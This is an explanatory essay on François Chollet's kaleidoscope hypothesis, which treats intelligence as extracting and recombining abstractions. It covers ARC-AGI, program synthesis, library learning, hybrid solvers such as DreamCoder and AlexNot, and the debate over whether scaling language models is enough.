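# François Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis: intelligence as extracting and recombining abstractions

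## What does the kaleidoscope hypothesis claim?

The kaleidoscope hypothesis is a proposal by François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, that the world looks endlessly varied but consists of a small number of elements recurring in new arrangements. On this view, intelligence is the ability to extract those elements from past experience and recombine them in unfamiliar situations. The name comes from the toy, a tube in which mirrors multiply a few bits of coloured glass into patterns that rarely repeat.

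Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and the ARC-AGI tests of machine intelligence. He also co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on those tests, and a research lab called Ndea. The theme of the hypothesis goes back at least to a Harvard talk by Chollet (2021), *Why abstraction is the key to intelligence, and what we're still missing*, though the name does not appear in the talk's announcement. It does appear in his slides for a computer-vision workshop, *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023). He returned to the idea in an August 2024 keynote at the AGI-24 conference (transcript hosted by Metacast) and in a November interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024). He presented the hypothesis again on 16 June 2025 at AI Startup School in San Francisco, in a talk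 that the Y Combinator Startup Podcast released as *François Chollet* (2025). The fullest written version is in chapter 19 of the third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025).

### A claim about the world and a claim about intelligence

In the book, Chollet argues that intelligence would not help anyone cope with a future that shared nothing with the past. People do cope with new things, so those things must have something old in them. Someone from the seventeenth century who saw a jet plane might call it a large metal bird, and a shopper finds the way around a strange supermarket by relating it to familiar ones. Chollet thinks such likenesses exist in the world as well as in the mind. Animals resemble each other because they share ancestors, silica crystals resemble ice crystals, and "Electromagnetism is analogous to gravity." He generalises this to "a few seeds, endless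 variation", meaning that a description of the universe needs only a "relatively small" number of "atoms of meaning", and that everything around us is made by recombining them.

The 2023 slides make the more modest claim that the complexity of any one domain comes from repeating, composing, transforming and instantiating a small number of "kernels of structure". In this version, chess, chemistry and cookery could each have their own kernels, whereas the book describes a single set for all domains.

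The second claim is that intelligence has two parts, abstraction acquisition and on-the-fly recombination. An abstraction is Chollet's term for an atom that someone has extracted from experience. Abstraction acquisition draws compact, reusable patterns from a stream of data, either by similarity or by exact shared structure. On-the-fly recombination selects some of these patterns and combines them into a model of the current situation. Both have to be efficient, and Chollet calls people "not very intelligent" if they have to enumerate every possible move on a chess board to find the best one.

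The claim about intelligence requires the claim about the world to hold at least locally, because without recurring elements there would be nothing to extract. The claim about the world does not depend on the claim about intelligence, because a world could consist of very few atoms that an observer could not detect. An encrypted message, for example, is produced from ordinary text by a short program and a short key, but it looks like noise to a reader without the key.

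### What an abstraction keeps and what it loses

The likeness between electromagnetism and gravity gets one sentence in the book and repays a closer look. Newton's law gives the attraction between two masses at a distance r as F = G·m₁·m₂/r². Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges at rest as F = k·q₁·q₂/r². Strip out the names and both have one form:

F = c·a·b/r²

The abstract form of the inverse-square law preserves how force changes with distance and with the two masses or charges. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, and doubling either mass or charge doubles it. The form also preserves any result that can be derived from it mathematically. Newton had proved that a uniform hollow shell exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it. In 1767 Joseph Priestley, who had found no electrical force inside a charged metal vessel, inferred that electricity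 must also follow the inverse-square law, eighteen years before Coulomb published his measurements. Priestley used a result about gravity to interpret an observation about electricity, which is the kind of reuse Chollet has in mind.

The shared form leaves out the sign of the force. Mass comes in one kind and always attracts, while charge comes in two kinds, and like charges repel. Someone who carried over the attraction along with the formula would expect two electrons to fall together. The electric repulsion between two protons is about 10³⁶ times as strong as their gravitational attraction, but gravity still governs the planets' motion because the positive and negative charges in a large body cancel, while its masses only add up. The form also omits magnetism, which appears when charges move. The analogy is sound, but whoever uses it has to know which of the missing details to put back.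 Recombination depends largely on that knowledge, which a list of atoms does not include.

Others put analogy at the centre of thought long before Chollet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has called it the core of cognition, and in the 1980s he and his student Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, most people say that ijk should change to ijl. For iijjkk they tend to prefer iijjll, replacing the last group of letters instead of just the last letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this "slippage", in which a concept changes to suit its context, and regard it as the heart of analogy. Slippage is a little hard to reconcile with the image of a kaleidoscope's glass beads, which keep their shape. But Mitchell and Chollet share many concerns, and in 2020 they taught a tutorial together, *Abstraction & Reasoning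 in AI systems*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Mitchell also discussed why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

### Few atoms, but how long are the recipes?

The hypothesis is informative only if there are few atoms and it takes little further information to specify how they combine into a new situation. The claim that there are few atoms is weak by itself, because every photograph, song and novel on a computer is a combination of two symbols, 0 and 1, and knowing that teaches us little about novels.

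Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics, makes this exact by defining the complexity, or information content, of a string of bits as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print the 1,000-bit string made by repeating 01 five hundred times. A typical random string of 1,000 bits has no such program. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

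A long sequence of coin tosses has only two basic elements, heads and tails, but there is almost always no short program that generates it. The first million binary digits of π look just as disorderly, yet a program of a few lines can print them all. On a reading that makes it a substantive claim, the kaleidoscope hypothesis is that the world is more like the digits of π than like coin tosses.

Chollet's earlier work partly supports this reading. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Learning can help only in a world with some special structure, and Chollet lists a modular, hierarchical organisation of information in the universe among the assumptions people may be born with. But the paper also sketches a program that would invent test tasks, and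 Chollet wants it to draw on the real world because he assumes the real world has "incompressible complexity". The two passages are compatible if there are few kinds of thing but their arrangement is hard to compress. It may take far more bits to record where every tree in a forest stands than to specify what a tree is. If so, the hypothesis can only mean that the part of the world that matters for acting compresses well, not the whole world.

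Chollet does not specify how many atoms count as "relatively small", and any two things are alike in some respect if the terms of comparison can be chosen freely, so a fair test of the hypothesis would have to fix its terms beforehand. For example, a learner could build a library of abstractions from the first thousand situations in some domain. Over the next thousand, one could record how many new abstractions the learner has to add and how many bits it takes to describe each situation using the library. If the hypothesis is right, the learner adds fewer and fewer abstractions and the descriptions stay short. If the library grows in proportion to experience, or the descriptions remain about as long as the raw data, the hypothesis is wrong for that domain. Real cases may well fall in between. The number of different words in an English text keeps rising, roughly with the square root of its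 length, while the number of different letters stops at 26, and it is unclear which of these corresponds to the number of atoms.

The hypothesis might also fail if open-ended intelligence has to invent primitives as well as compose the ones it has, as *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) claims. If science kept needing concepts that no combination of earlier concepts could express, there would be no reason to think the number of primitives is small. Chollet could reply that each new concept was already a primitive that nobody had identified yet, but that reply would fit any discovery unless he also set a limit on the number of primitives.

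### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet defines intelligence more carefully in *Deep Learning with Python*, as a conversion ratio between the relevant information a system has, whether innate or from experience, and its future "operating area", the range of new situations in which it can behave appropriately. If two systems have the same knowledge and the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one can then handle a wider range of new situations.

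The formal version is in the 2019 paper. If one leaves out the weights for the value of tasks and the likelihood of different courses of training, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and intelligence is the average over all tasks in a chosen scope. Priors are the share of the solution that the system possessed at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gained in training. Suppose two learners begin with 2 units of priors and reach the same skill at the same task, one after 2 units of experience and the other after 8. The first divides by 4 and the second by 10, so the first scores two and a half times as high. Generalization difficulty is the subtler term. It measures how far the shortest program that fits the training examples falls short of what the test demands. Where that program already does well on the test, the difficulty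 is zero, and success there is no evidence of intelligence. All these quantities rest on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can compute, so in practice the formula is a guide for designing tests.

This definition separates skill from intelligence. In the AGI-24 keynote, Chollet compared skill to a road network, which serves the places it already joins, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places as the need arises. He used the analogy again in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. In this analogy, a trained program is a stretch of road, and however good it is, it would be a mistake to credit it with the company's ability to build new roads.

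Developers can also produce skill with large amounts of training data. Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that with unlimited data, even a lookup table that returns the stored action for the most similar past situation could master any video game. His real-life example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years' worth of the game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

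The 2019 formula measures efficiency only in terms of information, though Chollet mentions that other definitions might include computation, time, energy and risk. The chess player in the book who enumerates every move is wasting computation, which is a different fault from needing too much experience. The distinction matters in practice because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's tests, compared performance with cost and found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

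Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency may not cover everything people mean by the word. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) likes the definition but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, which he accepts as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet took a similar position in 2019, when he offered his definition as a useful one among many valid ones. In his 2024 keynote, he made the stronger claim that there is little more to intelligence than sensitivity to analogies.

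### ARC-AGI

To measure the ratio, a tester has to control what the test-takers already know and then give them something new. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, for this purpose. Each task in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, each made up of an input and an output. The test-taker then sees a new input and has to construct the output, including its height, its width and the colour of every cell. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The test-taker has three tries, and only a completely correct grid counts.

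In one simple puzzle, every input contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the output, the red shape has moved towards the blue one until the two touch. The rule isn't stated, so the solver has to infer it from the examples, then apply it to a new grid by finding the red shape and sliding it across.

Solving an ARC task takes no language or schooling, but it does take some knowledge, such as that adjoining cells of one colour form an object, that the object remains the same object when it moves, and that contact can stop it. Developmental psychologists call this core knowledge and think that people are born with it. Chollet adopts four systems of core knowledge, covering objects and their elementary physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. He limits ARC tasks to these four so that people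 and machines can start from similar priors. He concedes that psychologists have not settled the exact list and that his puzzles may not capture it well.

Experience is harder to control. If a system or its developers have seen a task before, they can store the answer, and the test then measures memory. So each task has its own rule. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because anyone who reverse-engineered a task-generating program could solve everything it produced. Chollet also kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks private. Even so, he admitted in the 2023 slides that he had not foreseen test-takers trained on the whole internet. Large language models are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and their training data included solutions to public ARC tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub.

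ARC-AGI can test the hypothesis's claim about intelligence but not its claim about the world. Its designers composed the tasks from a short list of core concepts, so the puzzles consist of a few elements combined in simple ways by design, and a perfect score would not show whether the world has the same structure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the concern that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of abstraction puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC results predict performance at anything else.

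The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids and made the tasks harder. The third replaces the grids with unfamiliar interactive games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test measures "action efficiency", the number of turns a player needs to solve a new environment on first contact, and an AI system beats the test when it matches or exceeds human efficiency on average across the private games. This measure is closer to the conversion ratio than a count of solved puzzles is, because it includes how much experience the player needs. However, it counts only the turns inside the game and leaves out earlier training.

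## How could a machine extract building blocks and recombine them?

To extract an abstraction, a machine first has to detect that two things are alike. Chollet thinks there are only two ways to do this: measuring how close the things are, or checking whether they share exactly the same structure. His proposals for a more general AI depend on combining the two methods.

### Two kinds of likeness

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet illustrates closeness with a back garden full of beetles of several species. Anyone who looks at enough of them begins to group similar beetles and merge each group into a prototype, an average beetle that matches no actual one. They can then classify a new beetle by finding the nearest prototype, which also gives them a guess at whether it bites or eats apples. If length were the only measurement, beetles of 8, 9 and 10 millimetres would average to a prototype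 of 9, and beetles of 21, 22 and 26 to one of 23. A new beetle of 12 millimetres would join the first group. Chollet calls this value-centric abstraction. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, works much like this, and he thinks the rest of modern machine learning does too, with far more measurements.

Program-centric abstraction is what programmers do when they tidy up their code. Suppose one program drops the lowest of a list of exam marks and averages the rest, while another converts a list of temperatures to Celsius and averages those. The programs differ overall, but they share a piece. If you draw each as a graph, with arrows from each operation to the next, both graphs show a list going into "sum" and "count", and the two results going into "divide". Mathematicians call such a match a subgraph isomorphism. The programmer cuts the piece out, names it "mean" and calls it from both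 places. The match must be exact, so a program that divides by the count minus one doesn't qualify, even if its code looks similar. The similarity between gravity and electricity is also program-centric, because the two laws have the same formula once the names are removed.

Two programs can be enough to reveal a piece they share, but forming a reliable prototype takes many examples. The two kinds of abstraction also suit different tasks. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length, but a neural network trained to sort five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining to sort ten. Chollet reckons that thousands of lines of hand-coded rules might recognise 90% of handwritten digits, but that a trained network does better with much less effort. He grants that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, because a network can imitate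 a discrete program, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. He also thinks almost all thought mixes them. A mathematician, for example, writes a proof in exact steps but chooses the steps by a vague sense of where the proof is going.

### Chollet's ladder

Abstractions also differ in how far they reach. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, arrange them as a spectrum, with addition as the example. (Mike Knoop co-founded both the ARC Prize Foundation and Ndea with Chollet.)

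The lowest level consists of single stored facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. A system with only these facts cannot answer 2 + 4.

An approximate function is one level up from stored facts and fills the gaps between them. A curve fitted to many sums of numbers below 100 will return something close to 75 for 31 + 44, even if that sum was not in the data. But it may return 74, and it may be far off for 31,000 + 44,000.

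An exact model of addition is a procedure that works for any numbers. Chollet writes his with operations on binary digits, and a common version needs only two. One adds each column and ignores the carries, and the other finds the carries and moves them one place to the left. Repeating both on the results until no carries are left gives the sum. For 5 + 3, or 101 + 011 in binary, the first round gives column sums of 110 and carries of 010. The second round gives 100 and 100, the third gives 000 and 1000, and the fourth gives 1000, or 8, with no carries left. In October 2024, Chollet placed the language models of the time between the approximate function and the exact model because they could not yet add reliably.

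A pocket calculator has an exact model of addition, but its designers did the abstracting. At the next level, which Chollet identifies with intelligence, the machine makes the model itself, working out the carrying procedure from example sums. At the top level, which he identifies with artificial general intelligence, the machine does this from as few examples as possible.

### Searching for a program

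Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits a set of examples, is an established way to get an exact model from very little data. It starts from a small programming language whose operators are the building blocks. For lists of numbers, the operators might include "sort", "reverse", "double every number" and "swap the last two". The synthesiser combines operators into candidate programs and runs each one on the example inputs.

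Suppose the list 3, 1, 2 should become 6, 4, 2. The candidate "sort, reverse, double" produces 1, 2, 3, then 3, 2, 1, then 6, 4, 2, and passes. The shorter candidate "swap the last two, double" also passes. A second example, in which 1, 5, 4 should become 10, 8, 2, rules out the shorter candidate because it would return 2, 8, 10.

This method suits ARC puzzles, using operators that move, mirror or recolour shapes. Knoop and Chollet report that the winning entries in the first ARC competition, in 2020, all used program synthesis, and that the best solved 19% of the tasks by brute force. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the same year, scored zero. Chollet said in his AGI-24 keynote, transcribed by Metacast, that all the 2020 submissions combined solved about half the tasks.

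In the keynote, Chollet also pointed out that program search is handicapped because its check returns only pass or fail. When a neural network trains, each small adjustment makes the error slightly larger or smaller, and the training algorithm follows that slope toward lower error. A program with five of its six steps correct usually fails just as a random one does, so a plain search has no slope to follow and has to try every possibility.

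With ten operators to choose from at each step, there are 10⁶ = 1,000,000 programs of six steps. At a thousand checks a second, trying them all takes about 17 minutes. Trying all 10¹² programs of twelve steps would take about 32 years. In practical languages the number of programs grows even faster, because operators take arguments and programs branch. Chollet says that, because of this combinatorial explosion, program synthesis can so far produce only very short programs.

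### Turning a recurring piece into an operator

One remedy is to make the programs shorter. In a technique called library learning, if the same three steps keep turning up in solved problems, the system can store them as an eleventh operator. A six-step program that contains those three steps then takes only four. There are 11⁴ = 14,641 four-step programs, about 68 times fewer than the million six-step programs possible with the original ten operators.

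The larger vocabulary slows down every search for a program that doesn't use the new operator. A six-step program without it is now one of 11⁶ = 1,771,561 candidates, 77% more than before. For a set of problems that all take six steps in the original language, the eleventh operator shortens the average search only if it helps with at least 44% of them.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* sets two conditions for adding a new primitive. It must save more code across a family of tasks than its own definition takes up, and it must let the search solve some tasks that it could not solve before within the same limit on computation. The eleventh operator can meet both. Each step in the ten-operator language takes about 3.3 bits to write down, so defining the three-step piece takes about 10 bits. Each program that uses the piece shrinks from 19.9 bits to 13.8, so two uses save more than the definition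 takes up. The operator can also make new tasks solvable, because a search limited to 100,000 candidates cannot cover all the six-step programs but can easily cover the four-step ones.

However, a new operator can lengthen the search even when it shortens the code. Suppose a quarter of the programs use the new operator. The code gets shorter overall, because each of the other programs grows by less than a bit, but the average search grows from 1,000,000 candidates to about 1,330,000. A system that keeps whatever compresses its past solutions can therefore slow itself down, unless it also learns when to leave an operator out.

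DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, both extracts building blocks and recombines them. In its "wake" phase it solves problems by combining the operators it has. In its "sleep" phase it looks for fragments that recur in the solutions and adds them to its library. It also trains a neural network, on both solved and made-up problems, to predict which operators a new problem will need. A later system, Stitch, specialises in extracting recurring fragments from large collections of programs.

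Some newer systems keep what they learn in the weights of a neural network instead of a list of named operators. ARC Prize gave its second paper award of 2025 to Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer for a language model that writes programs, improves them by evolutionary search and then trains on the results. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) applies gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to the search for programs. This would indicate which changes improve a program, which a pass-or-fail check can't do. Its acknowledgements include thanks to Chollet for early conversations about a neural program designed to handle repetition and generalise to different lengths.

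### Chollet's hybrid

A neural network can also cut down the search by ranking the operators at each step. If it keeps the best three out of ten, only 3⁶ = 729 six-step candidates remain. The right program is among them only if the network kept the right operator at all six steps. If it does so 90% of the time, independently at each step, the chance is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A search that tried every program whenever the short list failed would still test about 469,000 candidates on average. Keeping five operators per step might work better. That leaves 15,625 candidates, but if it raised the success rate per step to 99%, the right program would be among them 94% of the time and the average would fall to about 74,000.

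Chollet's proposal centres on this kind of guided search. He compares it to chess, where players use experience to spot promising moves and calculate only a few lines of play. He also compares it to using a map of the Paris metro. Checking every sequence of stations would take far too long, but a traveller with a map can draw a line between two stations, see roughly which others lie on the way, and check only the few routes near that line.

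A metro map works because stations that are close on paper tend to be close by train. Programs are harder to map because changing one operator can change the whole output, and Chollet conceded in the keynote that program space is "very nonlinear". Deep learning needs smooth variation and plenty of data, and a single ARC puzzle with two to four examples has neither. He expects to find both at two other levels. One is perception, where a network can learn to pick out the objects in a grid. The other is the whole range of puzzles and the programs that solve them, where he thinks similar puzzles may have similar solutions. The usefulness of the guide depends on that assumption, which has to be tested empirically.

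AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, already combined learned intuition with exact search, but people wrote the search by hand. Chollet wants a system that learns both. It would also have a library of abstractions that grows with every problem, as The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes. Some entries would be exact programs and others trained networks, and all copies of the system would share them, so none would have to solve a problem another had already solved. The search would need learned intuition to guide it, because a library of a thousand operators allows 10¹⁸ six-step programs.

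Chollet left Google after ten years and founded Ndea with Knoop to pursue this combination, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. In April 2026 Ndea posted an interview with Ellis about DreamCoder. The same week, it said it was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself" called Symbolic Descent. The name suggests a counterpart to gradient descent that works on symbols. The statement goes further than Chollet's textbook, in which program synthesis complements deep learning rather than replacing it.

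*Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) presents another hybrid, an ARC solver that writes its solutions as programs about objects. It represents these programs as vectors so that neural intuition and step-by-step reasoning can both work on them.

### AlexNot, a solver without neural networks

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tried the symbolic half by itself with AlexNot (2026), a program that contains no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, balancing the program's errors against its length. Because errors come in degrees, the search can rank imperfect programs instead of only passing or failing them. AlexNot evolves programs by repeatedly varying the better candidates, and uses pattern-matchers based on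 core knowledge in place of intuition. It returns a range of answers with approximate probabilities, and a person can read all of its reasoning.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three scores of the 2025 competition and over 5,000 times cheaper. ARC Prize lists those scores as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 per task, so AlexNot is close to third place and well behind first. The scores are not strictly comparable because the competition used private tasks, and AlexNot's score represents only 16 of the 120 public tasks.

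Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the site that hosts the competition. This is some evidence that the two systems solve different puzzles, though NVARC's own score of 24.0% may come from a different set of tasks. The combined score is also far below the best result. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize by scoring 91.25% on hidden tasks. AlexNot stands out for how much it does for a few thousandths of a cent. A variant of it also rediscovered differential equations from sparse, noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business, so the approach is not limited to coloured grids.

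### Learning chunks and slots from a sequence

AlexNot and DreamCoder begin with building blocks that people chose. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (Wu, Dayan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that begins with an empty dictionary. The model reads a sequence of symbols and counts how often each one follows another. When two items appear together more often than chance would explain, it joins them into a chunk. When different chunks appear between the same neighbours, it groups them as a variable. For example, if ABC and DC both appear between A and ED, the model treats them as possible values of one variable.

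The researchers compared the model with 112 people who memorised sequences of twelve colours. One group practised on the same sequence for 40 trials. The other group's sequence had nine fixed colours and three slots, in the second, sixth and tenth places, each of which could hold any of three colours. Both groups then moved on to sequences with the fixed colours in a new order and the slots in the same places. The people who had practised with slots recalled the new sequences faster. The less probable a sequence was under the model, the longer people took to recall it, with a correlation of 0.86 during practice and 0.7 after the change. GPT-2 and several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gained nothing from practice with slots, but results from such old models are weak evidence about current systems.

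Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, describes learned chunks as primitives for "seeing the new via composing the known", which is close to Chollet's account. The results on ordinary text are more mixed. On short samples from four collections of English, the model's dictionaries were three to six times smaller than those of LZ78, a standard compression algorithm, but its encoded text was longer on three of the four.

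### Does recombination ever produce a new primitive?

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Yuan Cao and Haiqian Yang argue that an open-ended system would have to invent primitives. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model trained without any mathematics, and ask whether it would form the concept of number, store it and reuse it elsewhere. They say no current system does this, but grant that DreamCoder and Stitch invent primitives in a limited way, within a formal language and with tasks and a checker that people supply.

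Chollet can answer much of this, because he describes acquiring abstractions as half of intelligence, and this process keeps adding to the library. Value-centric abstraction can even add primitives that are not built from earlier code, as when someone who has looked at many insects forms the idea of a beetle.

It is less clear that a library entry is a new primitive in Cao and Yang's sense. The eleventh operator does nothing that the first ten could not do in three steps, so it changes which programs a search can find in time but not which programs are possible. The same is true of some great conceptual inventions. Cao and Yang include negative numbers among these, and mathematicians can define −2 as a pair of natural numbers such as (3, 5), read as 3 minus 5. If negative numbers are a recombination, then much of invention consists of finding the right combination and seeing that it is worth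 keeping.

Chollet's account is less helpful on how a system would recognise a new concept's value. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap: the problems that would prove a concept's value may not exist yet when someone first thinks of it. In 1545 Girolamo Cardano calculated with the square roots of negative numbers and thought the result subtle but useless. Electrical engineers now routinely use such numbers to analyse alternating current. A system that adds code to its library only after the code has recurred would not have stored Cardano's idea. The system could keep some unproven abstractions in case they become useful, but each one makes every later search longer, and Chollet gives no rule for choosing which to keep.

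## Why does Chollet think larger models are not enough, and what do scaling proponents reply?

Chollet's hybrid would be unnecessary if neural networks learned to recombine their abstractions simply by growing. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes the belief that they would as the dogma of early 2023, when GPT-4 had just come out and looked like a scaled-up GPT-3. People expected general intelligence to emerge from GPT-5 through further scaling. On this scaling-only view, scaling up pretraining is enough by itself.

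### Who holds the scaling-only view?

Scaling proponents usually propose more than pretraining. Dwarkesh Patel argued against Chollet, partly as devil's advocate, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a June 2024 podcast. He said the "scale maximalists" he knew also wanted test-time computation and reinforcement learning, which would reward a model for lines of reasoning that end in correct answers. They thought both would be fairly easy to add to a large pretrained model.

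The same month, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. Greenblatt (2024) thought language models could plausibly come to speed up research and development massively, given between a hundred and ten billion times more effective training computation, plus tools and supporting software.

Neither man defends pretraining alone, so an argument against the scaling-only view doesn't refute most of their position. They disagree with Chollet about which part is hard. Patel's friends thought that pretraining builds the valuable part, a library of representations, and that the rest is engineering. Chollet answered that building a bigger memory only requires more data, while the system that reasons with it is "the very hard and unobvious part".

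### From a world of few atoms to a limit on networks

Chollet's case can be laid out in four steps:

1. Everything we meet is a recombination of a few atoms of meaning.
2. Intelligence therefore has to acquire abstractions and also recombine them on the fly.
3. A trained network with fixed weights has acquired abstractions but cannot recombine them.
4. Enlarging the network gives it more abstractions, but not the ability to recombine them.

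The claim about the world doesn't support the claim about networks. If anything, it should encourage scaling proponents, because if the atoms are few, a training set the size of the web probably contains nearly all of them, in many combinations. Chollet also told Patel that language models have a limited number of parameters, so they have to compress what they learn and express new programs in terms of pieces they already have. Someone can accept all of this and still expect large networks to become intelligent.

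Chollet's argument therefore depends on the claim that a fixed network cannot recombine abstractions. He calls such a network an "interpolative database", in which the prompt is an address and the model fetches whatever program is stored near it. His example is a request to explain how to sort a list in Python while talking like a pirate. The model retrieves the facts about sorting, then retrieves a pirate style and applies it. That looks like a small recombination, since the training data probably contains few explanations of Python in pirate style.

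Fixed weights don't rule out more ambitious recombination either. A computer's processor keeps the same circuits while it runs programs its designers never saw, because the program and its intermediate results sit in memory. The prompt and the text a language model has written so far could serve as its memory in the same way. Chollet also argues that a network is a poor fit for discrete steps, such as carrying a digit, because it is a fixed chain of smooth transformations. This is a good reason to expect trouble when a model has to answer at once, but a weaker one when it can write down each step and read it back.

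### Is it memory or learning?

Patel doubted that people are so different from models. He argued that people become mathematicians through years of drilling algebra, then geometry, then calculus, not by being shown the axioms of set theory as babies, and that a model's training might be similar. Chollet agreed that "what you learn in school is mostly memorization" and that reasoning needs a stock of building blocks, but he said people can also solve problems without a stored method when they have to.

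Chollet and Patel tried this out on a school problem. In a class of 30, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, so how many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Chollet said that recalling the template and filling in the numbers is reasoning in one sense, but that reasoning in the harder sense means assembling a new program when no template fits. Patel complained that we say a child who can solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, but say a machine that can do the same has memorised it. I think his complaint is fair about how we use those words.

 

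The dispute is meaningful only if some task can distinguish recalling a template from building a new one. Patel offered an example from Google's work on Gemini 1.5, in which researchers put a dictionary and grammar book of a language with fewer than 200 living speakers into the prompt, and the model could then translate it. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt while its weights stay the same. Chollet assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its vast training data. He said that if models could really learn in context, they would do well on ARC puzzles, which are simple but new.

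### The trick questions and the ciphers

Chollet's best-known examples are altered trick questions. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the version with one kilo of each. In another riddle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, models usually get it right for common values such as N = 3 and M = 2, but soon go wrong with others.

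People make this kind of mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. Chollet says the difference is that people can correct themselves, while developers have to patch a model one question at a time. He says over 25,000 people work full time on reviewing failures and writing better answers. Patching makes a model's later success hard to interpret, because he can always attribute it to a patch. But he also predicts that the model will fail a patched question again if it is changed slightly, and anyone can test that by giving a current model newly written variants.

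A cleaner example is the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns A into D. Chollet told Patel that models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common online, but not nine. Since nine is no harder than three for anyone who knows the method, the models must have stored particular cases. His examples date from before models routinely wrote out long reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A model that works letter by letter needs no more steps for nine than for three, and one that runs code can apply any shift exactly.

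### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested a similar weakness in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Thirty facts put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 put the description first. When questions followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer for 50.0% of name-first questions and 96.7% of description-first questions. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. Given the description from a name-first fact, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Neither changing the model's size nor adding more data made a difference.

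Questions about real people produced a milder version of the result. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-4 can read "A is B" and infer "B is A" without difficulty. The curse therefore fits poorly with Chollet's claim that networks are decent at acquiring abstractions but very bad at recombining them at test time, because the model uses the fact well at test time and the problem is how training stored it.

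In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (April 2026), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen taught Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length about its knowledge. The model became good at combining facts it had learned separately, for example inferring "dogs are warm-blooded" from "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". On such inferences it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning.

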